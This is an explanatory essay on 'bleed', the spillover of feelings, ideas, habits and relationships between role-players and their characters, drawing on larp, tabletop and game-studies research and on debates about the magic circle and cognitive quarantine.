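# Bleed between player and character in role-playing games, and what it suggests about role-playing language models

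## What is bleed, and in what kinds of play does it arise?

Bleed is role-players' word for what passes between a player and her character. Suppose a woman comes to a game straight from a quarrel at work, and the innkeeper she meant to play as a cheerful gossip comes out curt and sullen. Later, the innkeeper's son dies. The player has no son, but she is sad on the bus home and still a little sad at breakfast the next day. Players call the sullenness *bleed-in* because it passed from player to character, and the sadness *bleed-out* because it passed from character to player.

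Cases of bleed range from trivial to alarming. In *Social Conflict in Role-Playing Communities* (2013), the game scholar Sarah Lynne Bowman reported on interviews with thirty role-players from the United States and Europe. Five said that feelings from outside the game had affected a character's mood. One man described a year of depression and grief after his first character died.

### How the games run

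In a tabletop role-playing game, of which *Dungeons & Dragons* (1974) is the best known, a handful of people sit around a table and talk. One of them, the game master, describes where the characters are and what they see, and speaks for everyone in the fictional world who has no player. The others say what their characters try to do ("I step out of the car") and speak their characters' lines. When an action might fail, the game master and the rules, usually with dice, determine whether it succeeds, and the game master describes the result. Many groups keep the same characters for months or years, in what they call a campaign.

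In a larp, short for live-action role-playing, players wear costumes and walk and talk as their characters, so nobody has to describe the scene to them. The game master works mainly before play, inventing the setting, writing and casting the roles, and deciding who knows what. Katri Lassila gives an example in *Playground Worlds* (2008), a collection of essays by Nordic designers. In 2003 she and Laura Kalli ran a larp about a meeting of a secret society of villains. Every character was in fact a hero in disguise who believed that all the others were real villains. The players had to improvise what "the last meeting" had agreed. Then a servant brought in a note, and the society's leader announced that there was a traitor in the room. Each player took this to mean their own character, and most of the characters died in the fight that followed. The organisers had decided on the roles and the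 note, and the players improvised the rest without a narrator.

Freeform lies somewhere between these two. It usually means a short scenario for a few people in an ordinary room, with a game master who starts and directs a series of scenes. Tina Heebøll Arbjørn's *Road Rage*, for instance, is a two-hour scenario for four players. Its booklet contains a workshop to hold beforehand, a set of scenes, tasks for the game master in those scenes, and tools for escalating conflict. Players act with their bodies, as in a larp, but without sets or real props. Four chairs make a car, and a pen becomes a bouquet when one character hands it to another with a remark about roses. An hour later, half of the same pen is a knife. Tobias Wrigstad describes these tricks in *Playground Worlds*, along with another in which the game master crouches as she leads the characters into a shelter, to show that the roof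 is low. Swedish freeform grew up at conventions held in school classrooms, which probably explains much of this way of playing.

Wrigstad belongs to a group of designers who practise a variety of freeform called jeepform, and he is not a neutral judge of other forms. In his account, tabletop games simulate a world with rules and probabilities, and larps simulate it with real places and objects. He thinks players of both merely hope for a good story, whereas jeepform players set out to make one. Many tabletop groups and larpers would object (Lassila's villains, for example, were not very realistic), but the contrast does capture a difference in what players are trying to do. In the introduction to his own scenario *Travellers* (Wrigstad, 1998), he tells players that they cannot win or lose, and that their goal is to make as good a story as possible by acting as their characters.

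Bleed occurs in all of these forms. Bowman interviewed thirty people who had played tabletop games, several kinds of larp and online text games, and found their accounts strikingly similar. Fourteen said that long-term play creates a stronger attachment to the character, and twelve said that competitive play can start conflicts between players. These counts can't be read as rates for players in general, because Bowman deliberately recruited experienced players, several of them her friends and acquaintances. She asks readers to treat the counts as rough indications. They do suggest that a long tabletop campaign can produce as much bleed as a weekend larp.

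### Nordic larp

Much of the writing on bleed nevertheless comes from one tradition, Nordic larp. *Nordic Larp* (Stenros and Montola, 2010) documents thirty games from Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The games had six to a thousand players and lasted from an afternoon to a week. Stenros and Montola compare the label to "Hollywood films", in that the games have much in common but no single feature that all of them share.

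Players usually stay in character while inside the play area, often around the clock for several days, and go behind the scenes if they need a break. Rules are few and depend on trust. One game reduced its rules for violence to "pain hurts and death kills", meaning that players should act out injuries realistically instead of calculating damage. Many of the games have grim or political subjects. *Europa* dealt with the cruelty of refugee systems, *1942* with life in occupied Norway, and *Luminescence* with cancer. Hardly any of the organisers tried to make money, and Stenros and Montola think this freed them to take on such themes without worrying about a mainstream audience. The book showcases games chosen with the help of the community it describes, and its editors say that it does not portray ordinary larping in the four countries.

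The tradition also has an annual convention, first held in 1997 and best known by its Norwegian name, Knutepunkt, where larpers argue about what larp is and what it is for. They publish a book of essays most years. A community like that was likely to notice bleed and want a name for it. American players experienced bleed too, but several whom Bowman interviewed were surprised to learn that it had a name.

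### Where the word came from

The American designer Emily Care Boss coined the term "bleed" in a 2007 talk at Ropecon, a large Finnish role-playing convention. *Bleed* (Bowman, 2022), an encyclopedia entry that traces the term's history, gives the talk's title as "Romance and Gender in role playing games: Too hot to handle?" A word was needed for this subject because two people who play lovers for an evening have good reason to wonder whether their feelings are their own or their characters'.

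The first definition to spread online came from the dictionary of Vi åker jeep ("we go by jeep"), the jeepform collective, to which Boss also belonged. It covered thoughts as well as feelings, although the collective's games emphasized strong emotion. The jeepform designers deliberately made games that would produce bleed, which players had previously experienced by accident.

Academic researchers took up the word in 2010. The Finnish scholar Markus Montola interviewed people who had played two freeform scenarios with harsh themes. In a definition that Bowman quotes, he wrote that bleed-in occurs when players' ordinary lives influence the game, and bleed-out when "the game influences players despite the protective framing". This wording implies that players expect the framing to keep the game separate from their ordinary lives, but that the separation is incomplete. Annika Waern's *I'm in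 love with someone that doesn't exist!!* (2010) applied the idea to *Dragon Age*, a single-player computer game in which the player can court software-controlled companions. Drawing on blog posts and forum comments, she argued that the courtship sometimes has an effect similar to bleed.

Bowman's 2013 study widened the definition to include physical states and relationships. She thought the earlier focus on emotion was too narrow, partly because emotions affect how people reason, and partly because newer work in cognitive science had treated bleed as a natural result of how the brain works. In her interviews, three players described physical discomfort that affected a character's emotions, and four described couples whose characters fell into the couple's own habits with each other. A popular article she wrote in 2015 introduced the wider definition to the hobby at large. RPG Research's *Bleed*,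 a glossary entry that cites the article, lists feelings, thoughts, relationships and physical states. By 2022 Bowman had added ideologies and personality traits, and other writers had proposed many types of bleed, from romantic to procedural. Hugaas's definition in *Bleed and Identity* (2024) also includes values and opinions.

Each extension of the term covered something players had reported, but the word now applies to nearly any effect of a game on a person or of a person on a game. Bowman's 2013 list of bleed-in already includes "trolling", where a player baits another in character to make her angry for real. That looks more like a tactic than a spillover. Bowman acknowledges that the definition was still in flux, and that she sorted the accounts by her own judgment and by what participants themselves called bleed. Saying that a game caused bleed is therefore not very informative without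 also saying what carried over, and in which direction.

### Immersion, empathy and mistaken belief

People most often confuse bleed with immersion. Bowman uses "immersion" for thinking and feeling "as the character" in the moment. *The Vampire Foucault* (Spencer, 2022) defines it as the player's subjective experience of the character's perspective, and keeps "bleed" for what crosses between the game and life outside it. Immersion is a state and bleed is a transfer, and either can occur without the other. The woman playing the sullen innkeeper is bleeding in because she is not immersed, since the quarrel at work keeps her from thinking as the innkeeper would. Someone else may spend an hour thinking and feeling as a terrified soldier and carry none of that fear out of the game.

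Emotions felt during play are hard to classify. If a player's heart pounds while her character hides in a trench, the fear could be the character's or her own. Waern writes that the player shares emotions with the character to some extent, and on that reading a deeply immersed player is bleeding the whole time. Six of Bowman's interviewees came close to this view when they called bleed inevitable for anyone who immerses herself in a character. In everyday use, Nordic larpers often mean only the feelings that continue after the game ends. How common bleed is depends on which meaning is used, and writers do not always make clear which they mean.

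Bleed also differs from empathy with a fictional person. A reader who cries over the heroine of a novel feels for someone else, whose choices she can't affect. A player has made her character's choices and said the lines in the first person, so, unlike a reader, she can feel guilty about what her character did, or proud of it. Larp theorists call the player a "first-person audience" because she takes part in the story and watches it at the same time. Bowman thinks this double position gives players the distance they need to notice the spillover. Waern's *Dragon Age* players are a borderline case. Their love for a companion whom the computer controls resembles a reader's attachment to a hero, but they courted the companion themselves.

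Players can experience bleed without confusing fiction with fact. One of Bowman's interviewees discovered a secret affair between characters during a game and punched a fellow player hard enough to leave a bruise for weeks. The feelings of betrayal and antipathy towards the two players took several months to fade. By the participant's account, knowing that the affair was part of the game did not help. (Bowman classifies the episode as bleed-in, though the months of antipathy look like bleed-out. Strong cases often involve both.) Players do make smaller factual mistakes. Another interviewee, Brandi Dunn, recalled that she had once assumed people were like their characters, and that she dealt with this by meeting them for coffee.

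In the United States in the 1980s, critics blamed role-playing games for mental illness, suicide and devil worship, charges that Stenros and Montola call false. In the 1990s the alarm spread to the Nordic countries, where a Swedish drama teacher warned that larpers would lead an armed uprising. That history helps explain why some players resent any suggestion that games change them. Before defining bleed, even Beasts of War's *Roll For Insight*, a hobby column about its benefits, dismisses the idea that players lose track of reality. Three of Bowman's interviewees defended some version of "it's just a game". Two said that players are afraid to talk about bleed in case others judge them or they learn that something is wrong with them.

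### Why bleed counts as neutral and mostly unintended

Bowman describes bleed as neutral. The same process can leave a player with a year of grief or a lifelong fond memory, and whether people call it good or bad depends on their circumstances and their group's habits. Ten of her interviewees in 2013 described crying in character as a powerful experience with a lasting effect, and four valued bleed because it had taught them something about themselves. The study's darker stories should be read with its questions in mind, because Bowman asked specifically for cases in which bleed harmed people's lives or their groups. Kirsten Hageleit, one of the players she interviewed, did not expect anyone to role-play without taking on some of the character's emotional state, and thought this was bad only if people ignore it.

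Most bleed is also unintended. The woman on the bus did not choose to be sad about the innkeeper's son. Some players do seek it out: a Norwegian larper told Bowman that he deliberately opened himself up emotionally so that a game could affect him. Designers can also make bleed more likely, for instance by asking people to play characters whose lives resemble their own. But nobody can guarantee it. One player may go home shaken from a scene that leaves another merely tired, and some long-standing players say they have never experienced bleed.

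## What can pass between player and character?

Most of the writers who proposed kinds of bleed did not say how they related to one another. Kjell Hedgard Hugaas, a Norwegian game designer and trained actor, tried to organize them in his 2024 article. He treats emotional bleed, memetic bleed (ideas) and procedural bleed (the body and its habits) as basic components. He calls relationship, ego, emancipatory and identity bleed "complexes" because each combines several components or adds something else, such as a purpose for which players use bleed. He dropped "design bleed", the way a designer's outlook shapes a game, because nothing in it passes between player and character.

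Hugaas's model is a scheme for sorting what players report. He collected no new data for it and chose not to judge whether the kinds of bleed others had proposed were sound. The model doesn't show that feelings, ideas and habits pass between player and character through separate processes, and Hugaas says that no kind of bleed is purely basic or purely complex.

### Feelings, ideas and habits

Emotional bleed happens when feelings pass between player and character. The innkeeper's sullenness and the player's sadness on the bus are both examples. Most players who talk about bleed mean only this kind. It can be very slight. In *Bleed in Dungeons & Dragons*, Scholte Albers and de Wit quote a player who tends to speak up less in the game when feeling down.

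Memetic bleed is the passing of ideas, opinions and values between player and character. The name comes from "meme" in its original sense, a unit of culture that people pass on by imitation. *How high is your bleed threshold?* by Hendrik ten Napel describes a case of bleed-in. The performer Brennan Lee Mulligan was playing a character called Evan Kelmp when another character remarked that Kelmp seemed to think he had to be useful to his friends to deserve their friendship. Mulligan was surprised because the belief was his own and he had not given it to Kelmp on purpose.

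Hugaas illustrates bleed-out in *Bleed as Intrapersonal Conflict* with an imagined player whose character holds different religious or political beliefs from hers. After the game she may reaffirm her old convictions, or become curious about the character's and adopt some of them. The suggestion that this can happen without the player noticing has been controversial because it resembles what critics of the hobby claimed in the 1980s.

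In procedural bleed, posture, movement, perception and physical skill pass between player and character. A player who slouches may make her character slouch too, and someone who has played an upright queen for two days may still hold her back straight on the way home. Hugaas connects this with procedural memory, which lets people ride a bicycle without thinking about how. People are mostly unaware of using it, so he expects procedural bleed to go unreported more often than emotional bleed.

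### Relationships and the sense of self

Relationship bleed occurs when social ties pass between player and character. A character may warm quickly to another because their players are old friends, or two players may become friends because their characters were. Either case can involve all three components: affection, a belief that the other person is trustworthy, and a habit of standing next to them.

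The depth psychologist Whitney "Strix" Beltrán introduced the term "ego bleed" in 2012 because she thought writers were using "bleed" too loosely. She wanted a name for the transfer of personality traits and archetypes, as distinct from temporary moods. In Carl Jung's psychology, archetypes are figures such as the hero or the trickster that recur in myths everywhere. *A Conceptual Model of Bleed* (Hugaas, 2022) describes these patterns as crossing a boundary between the player's ego and the character. An example of ego bleed-in would be a man who looks after everyone in his family and creates one healer after another. Beltrán saw ego bleed-out as a slow change, in which a player who keeps acting as a hero takes some of the hero's ways into her own personality. Bowman quotes her as describing "mid- to long-term effects".

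Hugaas added identity bleed, which covers any effect of bleed on a player's sense of who she is. Players have described such effects on how they understood their gender or sexual orientation. All ego bleed counts as identity bleed, but identity bleed also includes social identities, such as belonging to a group, which get less attention in Jung's psychology. Ten Napel thinks Mulligan's belief about friendship, which passed from player to character, might also be identity bleed, depending on how deeply it was part of his personality. The remaining complex is emancipatory bleed, the designer Jonaya Kemper's term for when marginalized players use a character to experience some freedom from their marginalization.

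The complexes are therefore defined by different criteria. Relationship bleed is defined by what passes between player and character, while emancipatory bleed is defined by who is playing and what it does for them. One event can belong to several complexes.

### A shy player as a commander

Suppose a shy woman plays an army commander in a weekend larp. The commander apologises before every order on Friday but is shouting by Sunday. On Friday, the player's voice is too quiet for the yard (procedural bleed-in), she is nervous when people look at her (emotional bleed-in), and she thinks it rude to interrupt, so the commander lets every lieutenant finish speaking (memetic bleed-in).

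On the train home she feels proud, and a bit guilty about the scouts she sent to their deaths. This is emotional bleed-out. She talks to the conductor more loudly than she normally would, which is procedural bleed. She has also started to think that a late decision does more harm than a poor one. On Friday the commander believed this and she did not, so it is memetic bleed. On Monday she writes a long message to the man who played her favourite lieutenant, which looks like relationship bleed. If she now thinks of herself as someone who can lead, Hugaas would call this identity bleed.

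But some of this may not be bleed. She really did give a speech in front of forty people, which is good evidence that she can give speeches. Hugaas describes a similar case, in which a nervous speaker manages to speak in public during a larp and stops thinking of herself as bad at it, and he accepts that some changes of this kind come from conscious reflection without any bleed. The commander's opinion about late decisions is a clearer case of bleed, because events in an invented war are little evidence for it.

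Sorting the effects into components is also difficult. She might be talking loudly because her voice has got used to it, because she is still elated, or because she now thinks people ought to speak up. Hugaas offers no procedure for telling these apart. If she deliberately draws on the commander before a job interview, as he reports some players do with their characters, it is hard to say whether anything has spilled over, because she is using something she practised.

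### Players in love with a computer-game character

Romantic bleed is the most discussed form of relationship bleed. It usually involves two people whose characters were a couple. Bowman cites the designer Sanne Harder, who described the "larp crush" as an often involuntary attachment that can become an obsession. The *Dragon Age* players Waern studied are a more unusual case because they loved a scripted character.

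In *Dragon Age: Origins* (2009) the player leads a band of companions and can court four of them. A companion's approval score rises when the player gives them gifts or does things they approve of, and above a certain score the player can flirt with them. High approval also makes companions better fighters, so a player who cared only about winning would court most of them in turn.

Many players did not do this. Waern became interested after Alistair, a sweet and rather awkward companion, broke up with her character, which upset Waern. She searched the web for "romance" together with each companion's name, read the first 100 to 300 results, and followed threads until new comments stopped revealing new kinds of attachment, which gave her 62 entries. One player had trouble sleeping after her elf was unfaithful to Alistair. Another felt a little jealous when a newspaper printed a picture of the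 companion Zevran with another man. A third restarted the game with a new character and couldn't flirt with Alistair because he felt like a friend's boyfriend.

That last comment is probably the best evidence that this is bleed and not just a crush. A player who simply fancied Alistair had every reason to court him again. Her reluctance makes sense only if she still felt bound by her first character's relationship, which had never happened in the new game.

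Waern attributes the effect to bleed-in that the designers arranged, which then made bleed-out likely. She thinks they wrote Alistair to appeal to straight women players, because his romance is the most elaborate and is available only to female characters. The player's character has no voice and little personality, which leaves room for the player's own personality. Players must also eventually choose one companion, and they choose by their own taste. One man's experience fits this account. He played a woman who courted Alistair, but he identified with Alistair, who reminded him of his own awkward youth.

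These posts don't show how common such feelings are, because a search for posts about game romances finds people who feel strongly enough to post. Waern gives no statistics for that reason. The tone is also hard to read, since several of the confessions include "lol". She leaves open whether the feeling is love in a psychological sense, and compares it with teenagers' devotion to pop idols, which offers romance at a safe distance. In the 2011 journal version of the study, she argued that some players do fall in love "to some extent". Ntelia (2021) later wrote a doctoral thesis on whether this is possible, given that a computer game seems to require love to be quantifiable and fixed in advance. *Dragon Age* does quantify love, with an approval score, but this didn't deter these players.

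### Bleed that players do not notice

Hugaas proposed the *bleed perception threshold*, the intensity above which a player notices bleed, to explain why some players say they never have it. He argues that bleed still happens below the threshold. The threshold differs between people and varies with the situation, so a player might notice bleed during a larp, feel nothing on the way home, and notice it again two days later. He also suggests that players who think of themselves as people who don't experience bleed may be slower to notice it.

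This is plausible, since people overlook plenty of things about themselves, and Mulligan noticed his belief about friendship only when another character pointed it out. But a claim with such a threshold fits any evidence, because if a player denies any bleed, it can be said to have been below her threshold. In a later article, Hugaas makes the stronger claim that bleed "will always be part of any role-playing experience". His main reason is that, according to several theories of identity, people's sense of self is always changing. But it would then also change when they aren't role-playing, so the theories don't show that a character caused any particular change.

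Hugaas compares the threshold to those of hearing and pain, but the two comparisons suggest different answers about whether bleed can exist below it. A sound too faint for a listener to hear is still there, and a microphone can record it. An experimenter can measure the heat of a probe, but most people would say that a probe too cool to hurt causes no pain, not that it causes pain nobody feels. Procedural bleed seems more like sound, because a camera can record a posture that the player is unaware of. Emotional bleed may be more like pain, and it isn't obvious what a completely unfelt emotional spillover would be.

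To test the claim, researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on what players say about bleed. They could assign each character an arbitrary mannerism at random, with half the players tapping the table before speaking and the other half clasping their hands. A week later they could film everyone in an unrelated meeting, have people who don't know the roles count the gestures, and ask the players separately whether they had noticed any bleed. If players who said no still tapped more when their characters had been tappers, that would be good evidence of unnoticed bleed. If only those who said yes had picked up the gesture, that would suggest the measure works and would count against the idea that bleed also occurs below a threshold of awareness. Even then, researchers couldn't refute the claim that bleed always happens, because a defender could say that it took some other form, but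 they could at least estimate how often it happens.

Brain imaging is another possibility, and Hugaas describes two studies that might show how to use it. Broom and colleagues scanned *Game of Thrones* fans and found that thinking about a character and thinking about themselves produced overlapping brain activity, with more overlap for characters they felt close to. Brown and colleagues scanned actors who answered questions in character, and found reduced activity in areas involved in thinking about oneself. However, actors who answered as themselves in a British accent showed a similar pattern, so the reduction is not a specific sign of having become someone else. Both studies also measured brain activity while people had the character in mind, whereas bleed-out would have to show up afterwards.

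He proposes a Bleed Intensity Scale to measure players' subjective experience of bleed. It could be useful for comparing players who notice bleed, but it can't detect bleed that players are unaware of.

### A simpler grouping for questionnaires

Scholte Albers and de Wit needed categories that they could turn into questions for *Dungeons & Dragons* players. They thought the existing types of bleed varied too much in breadth, since emotional bleed covers every feeling and romantic bleed covers only one kind. They settled on four categories and wrote 18 statements, nine for each direction of bleed. They did this before Hugaas published his model and matched the two schemes later. The examples below paraphrase their statements.

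| Category | Closest kinds in Hugaas's model | Bleed-in | Bleed-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Emotional | My troubled mood shows in my character | Feelings from the game linger after the session |
| Social | Relationship | If I like a player, my character soon likes theirs | I like a player more because my character likes theirs |
| Cognitive | Memetic, ego, identity | My characters tend to share my political views | Playing my character has made me see a concept differently |
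| Behavioural | Procedural | My character carries themselves as I do | I carry myself differently after playing |

Emancipatory bleed has no counterpart. The cognitive category ranges from a changed opinion to greater self-confidence, which are quite different outcomes for the commander. Scholte Albers and de Wit say they were looking for observable signs of bleed, not the underlying psychology, but they collected players' own reports, so the threshold problem remains. They use the threshold to suggest that players with characters like themselves may have missed some bleed-in, and that players with very different characters may have found bleed easier to notice. Both suggestions are reasonable, but a questionnaire can't distinguish whether players experienced more bleed or just noticed it more easily.

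Some statements are also doubtful because they may describe deliberate choices. A player whose characters always share her politics may have decided to write them that way, and it is unclear why that should count as bleed.

The four categories are still the better choice for a survey. Respondents can answer a statement about their mood without learning any theory, and researchers can compare the scores of different groups. Hugaas's scheme is more useful in an interview, where the interviewer can follow up with someone who mentions only the commander's pride by asking about her voice and opinions too. Neither set of categories has much statistical support so far. When 42 players completed the questionnaire, their answers did not cluster into the four categories, and Scholte Albers and de Wit ended up analysing only bleed-in and bleed-out.

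## How separate is a game from the rest of life?

The idea of bleed assumes that a game has some kind of boundary that feelings and habits can cross. Game scholars usually call this boundary the magic circle. They have argued for years over whether it exists, often because they meant different things by the term.

### The magic circle

The phrase "magic circle" comes from *Homo Ludens* (1938), a study of play by the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga. He listed the magic circle with the card table, the temple and the tennis court among the "play-grounds", places that people mark off for a special purpose and where special rules hold. The phrase appears only six times in the English translation, according to *In Defence of a Magic Circle* (Stenros, 2014). But Huizinga applied it to law and war as well as to games, and *Erasing the Magic Circle* (Calleja, 2012) concludes that it was more to him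 than one example in a list.

Huizinga thought that a game's rules create complete order while people play, and that what happens in the game belongs to a temporary world outside ordinary life. He called play "disinterested", meaning that people don't do it to satisfy hunger or other needs. None of this implies that games leave players unchanged. His main argument was that play is found throughout culture, which would make little sense if games never affected anything outside them.

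The American game designers Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman turned the phrase into a general concept in their textbook *Rules of Play*. In *This Is Not a Game* (2003), an essay drawn from the book, they use it for the special place in time and space that a game creates, and they hold that every game has one. Their claim is mostly about meaning. A backgammon set on a coffee table is a decoration, and nobody minds if a piece is missing. Once two people sit down to play, the position of every piece matters, because the rules now define what Salen and Zimmerman call "a new reality". They say less about consequences. They borrow the psychologist Michael Apter's idea of a protective frame, a player's confidence that no harm can come to her, but that confidence doesn't guarantee her safety.

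Most of the trouble came from one sentence in the textbook, which describes the space inside the circle as "enclosed and separate from the real world". Read alone, it seems to say that nothing can pass between a game and the rest of life. But Salen and Zimmerman also say that a game is closed when considered as a set of rules, open or closed as an activity, depending on whether one counts the rest of the player's life, and open as a part of culture. In chess, for example, a bishop moves diagonally even if the players have quarrelled, but the quarrel may affect which move a player chooses.

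The circle does not have to be a place, either. In *Assassin*, a game popular on American campuses in the 1970s and 1980s, players hunted each other with dart guns for days or weeks, in between their other daily activities. Salen and Zimmerman describe it as deliberately blurring the line between the game and the rest of life. They think this line is fragile in any game and lasts only while players keep signalling to each other that they are playing.

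### What players bring with them

In *Final Fantasy XI*, a massively multiplayer online game, a crowd outside an auction house once slapped and shouted at a character called Kofgood because they believed his player was selling the game's currency for real money. Consalvo (2009) opens *There is No Magic Circle* with this scene because she thinks it can be explained only if the rules of everyday life still applied. In her view they always do, alongside the game's own rules and in competition with them.

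Consalvo interviewed players about cheating and found that they disagreed about what it was and when it was acceptable. She discusses a program that plays a *World of Warcraft* character automatically. The company that runs the game forbids it, and someone who thinks only in terms of a circle can see little more than that a rule was broken. One player uses the program to raise a character she can sell, and another uses it to skip stages she has already played several times. A bystander may resent the competition for resources or be glad that someone has cleared the area of monsters. Consalvo argues that to understand any of these players, one has to know what they want and what they already know about such games.

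Calleja makes the more general objection that no game can keep out players' personal and social histories. He quotes a player who had wanted to escape politics and etiquette but ended up leading a guild (a standing team of players) and complained that both "followed me in". Players in his own research on involvement in digital games never mentioned a moment when they entered a special playful attitude. This is weak evidence because people may not notice such a change, just as they seldom notice when they start using a different voice to talk to a child. He also argues that the concept is redundant in digital games because software enforces most of the rules; for example, a *World of Warcraft* player can't decide to make her character run twice as fast.

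Calleja wants to abandon the concept, but this last argument doesn't apply to the games where most discussion of bleed began. He accepts that physical games need some such distinction, because their players uphold the rules themselves. In a freeform scenario, for example, half a pen counts as a knife only because everyone in the room treats it as one.

### An agreement instead of a wall

Defenders of the magic circle reply that its critics are attacking a position nobody holds. Zimmerman has made fun of conference talks that set out to demolish the idea and then recommend paying attention to social context. The game scholar Jesper Juul points out that Huizinga, Salen and Zimmerman all described the circle as something players create. Stenros had trouble finding any scholar who insisted on a strict border. The closest was the French theorist Roger Caillois, who thought that professionals and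 cheats corrupt play. But even he claimed only that people ought to keep play separate, which suggests that it isn't always separate.

By 2010, when his definition of bleed appeared, Markus Montola had already offered a clearer version of the circle. Stenros quotes him as calling it "a metaphor and a ritualistic contract". Under the contract, players may not bring outside motives and personal histories into the game, or take its events out into ordinary life. The contract usually includes an alibi, the understanding that nobody judges a player by what her character does. Montola adds that what happens in a game is as real as anything else people do, and that the contract only gives it a special meaning.

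People forbid only what might otherwise happen, so a contract like this assumes that bleed can happen. The contract can also survive breaches that would disprove the existence of a wall. When Bowman's interviewee punched a fellow player over an affair between characters, the punch was a breach because the group understood that such things stayed in the game. Consalvo's opening scene also fits this version fairly well, since the crowd was angry with Kofgood for bringing real money into a place where they thought it didn't belong.

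Stenros separates this agreement from two things that writers often confuse with it. One is Apter's protective frame, which is one person's feeling. The other is what he calls an arena, a place or product that a culture sets aside for play. A tennis court, for example, is an arena even when it is empty. The distinction between the feeling and the agreement is useful for thinking about bleed, because a player can lose the feeling while the agreement is still in force. If a scene comes too close to her own divorce, she may stop feeling safe while everyone around her carries on with the game, and she may carry on too.

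Montola's wording is hard to apply to groups that play in order to be shaken, because they can hardly have agreed to keep their own lives out of the game. Stenros suggests that the contract around such games may be "a little different to begin with". That seems right, but it means the terms of the magic circle vary between groups, so one has to find out what a particular group agreed to.

### Person, player and character

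Consalvo and Calleja point to the sociologist Erving Goffman for a better account. Goffman took the idea of a frame from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who had asked how animals know that a playful nip is not an attack. A frame is a shared understanding of the kind of situation people are in, which they use to work out what an action means. Two people saying vows in a church may be getting married or rehearsing, and everyone present knows which. Goffman called the rehearsal a "keying" of the wedding because people openly agree to give a familiar activity a different meaning.

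He also described how a frame lets some things in and keeps others out. Chess players ignore whether the pieces are cardboard or gold, which he called a rule of irrelevance. Some facts about the players affect the game in a changed form. The youngest may go first, or the most respected member of a group may end up with the best character. Sometimes the frame can't keep out an outside event, and the game collapses.

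Gary Alan Fine applied this to tabletop games in *Shared Fantasy* (1983), based on his research among role-players. He found three frames in use at once: ordinary life, the rules of the game, and the fantasy world. In *The Invisible Rules of Role-Playing* (2008), Montola writes that people inhabit the first frame, players the second and characters the third. ("Player" here means a person only insofar as she is following the rules.) He gives an example of a rule for each frame: people shouldn't discuss other business during the game, a sword does damage equal to the roll of a ten-sided die, and anyone carrying a sword inside the city is fined.

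Suppose Anna plays a knight and Ben plays a thief, and the thief has just run away from a fight. Anna says, "You're a coward, and you always have been."

In the fantasy world, a knight has insulted a thief, who might reasonably draw his knife. In the frame of the rules, Anna may be complaining about tactics, since Ben's retreat left the others a fighter short. In some games, Ben may also have to roll dice to see whether the taunt makes the thief lose his temper. But Anna and Ben also share a flat, and last month he promised to support her in front of the landlord and then said nothing. The thief has existed for only three sessions, so Anna's "always" may be about Ben.

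Ben can answer in any of the three frames. He can say that the thief spits on the knight's boots, ask whether he should roll, or ask Anna if this is about the landlord. Whichever he picks, Anna's line may have had all three meanings, and she may not be sure herself how much of it was the knight's. If her resentment got into the line without her intending it, that is bleed-in. If Ben is still hurt the next day, that is bleed-out. If she deliberately used the knight to say something she didn't dare say herself, that isn't bleed. If she also meant Ben not to realise it, Goffman would call it a fabrication, an attempt to mislead someone about what is going on. According to First Person Scholar's review of Fine's book *Shared Fantasy*, he saw players use the fiction in a related way, threatening each other's characters with violence to keep the people playing them in line.

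Fine thought that players switch frames quickly and easily, and Consalvo prefers his account to the magic circle because nobody has to be simply inside or outside. Marinka Copier, in *Beyond The Magic Circle*, adds that people can still tell frames apart even when they are porous. Joking often depends on this ability. If Ben replies that the knight is brave for someone who hasn't dared to see a dentist in four years, the others laugh because they know the dentist belongs to the player's life and not the knight's.

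### The banana and the telephone

Frames account for what Ben takes the sentence to mean. Psychologists have asked what happens in the mind of someone who is pretending. In the 1980s Alan Leslie pointed out that pretence ought to confuse small children. A toddler who is still learning what telephones are sees her mother talk into a banana. If she stored this like any other observation, she would conclude that some telephones are bananas. She doesn't, so Leslie argued that her mind must keep pretend information apart from what she believes.

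Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich developed this into a model of how people pretend, which *Pretensive Shared Reality* (Kapitany, Hampejs and Goldstein, 2022) applies to role-playing games. The pretender puts a premise (this banana is a telephone) into a mental workspace separate from her beliefs. She reasons about it much as she would about anything else, and infers that there may be someone on the line. She adds details that don't follow from the premise, such as that the caller is her aunt. Then she acts on the pretence by holding the banana to her ear. Nichols and Stich call the separation between the workspace and her beliefs *cognitive quarantine*. The woman whose innkeeper lost a son can work out that there will be a funeral and that the inn will close for the day, but she doesn't order flowers because she doesn't believe anyone has died.

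She is still sad on the bus, though. Kapitany and colleagues argue that real grief over a character is a problem for any theory of strict quarantine, and that Nichols and Stich neglected how pretending affects the pretender's emotions. The second criticism seems fair, but the first depends on what the quarantine is supposed to contain. Kapitany and colleagues note that a grieving player still recognises where the grief comes from, and if so, her beliefs about what happened are correct. Sadness doesn't require a false belief. People can make themselves cry by imagining a funeral, and someone who has been crying for an hour doesn't calm down as soon as she remembers that the son was fictional.

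Habits carry over from a game even more easily. Someone who plays a queen for two days practises standing up straight whether or not she thinks she is a queen. *Let the Magic Circle Bleed* (Creane, 2021) observes that players leave a larp with the same body they had in it, including any muscle knot between the shoulder blades.

Creane also gives an example from *Undertale*, a computer game that can be finished without killing anyone. She killed one character early on, regretted it, erased her progress and started again, but the narrator kept bringing up the killing. She always knew that she hadn't really killed anybody, but she came away thinking of herself as someone capable of rash violence, and remembered insects she had killed because she was too lazy to carry them outside.

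Opinions are the hard case for quarantine. The shy player who commanded an army knows on Monday that no real scouts died, but she has kept the commander's opinion about late decisions. A quarantine on everything a character thinks would have prevented this, and Kapitany and colleagues suspect that Nichols and Stich would want one that complete. But to avoid the toddler's confusion about the banana, the mind only has to quarantine claims about what is true in the pretend world, and the commander's opinion about decisions is not a claim about the invented war. It takes experiments, such as Holmes and colleagues' test of quarantine, to find out whether players reliably keep even those claims separate.

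### What bleed refutes

If even one report of bleed is accurate, games are not completely separate from the rest of life. What happens in a game can also have consequences outside it, contrary to popular belief, since a player who gets bruised is still bruised when the game ends. Feeling safe is poor evidence of safety, because a player can be confident all weekend that a game won't affect her afterward and still be upset about it on Tuesday.

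Bleed is compatible with the claim that a game's rules form a closed system. A player's bad mood may lead her character to pick a fight, but the die roll still determines how much damage the character's sword does.

The agreement also still holds, but it can cover only what players control. Ben can agree not to hold the knight's insult against Anna, and keep his word, but he can't promise that it won't hurt him. Montola's contract makes sense as a set of rules about what players do and how they treat each other afterwards, but not as a ban on feelings.

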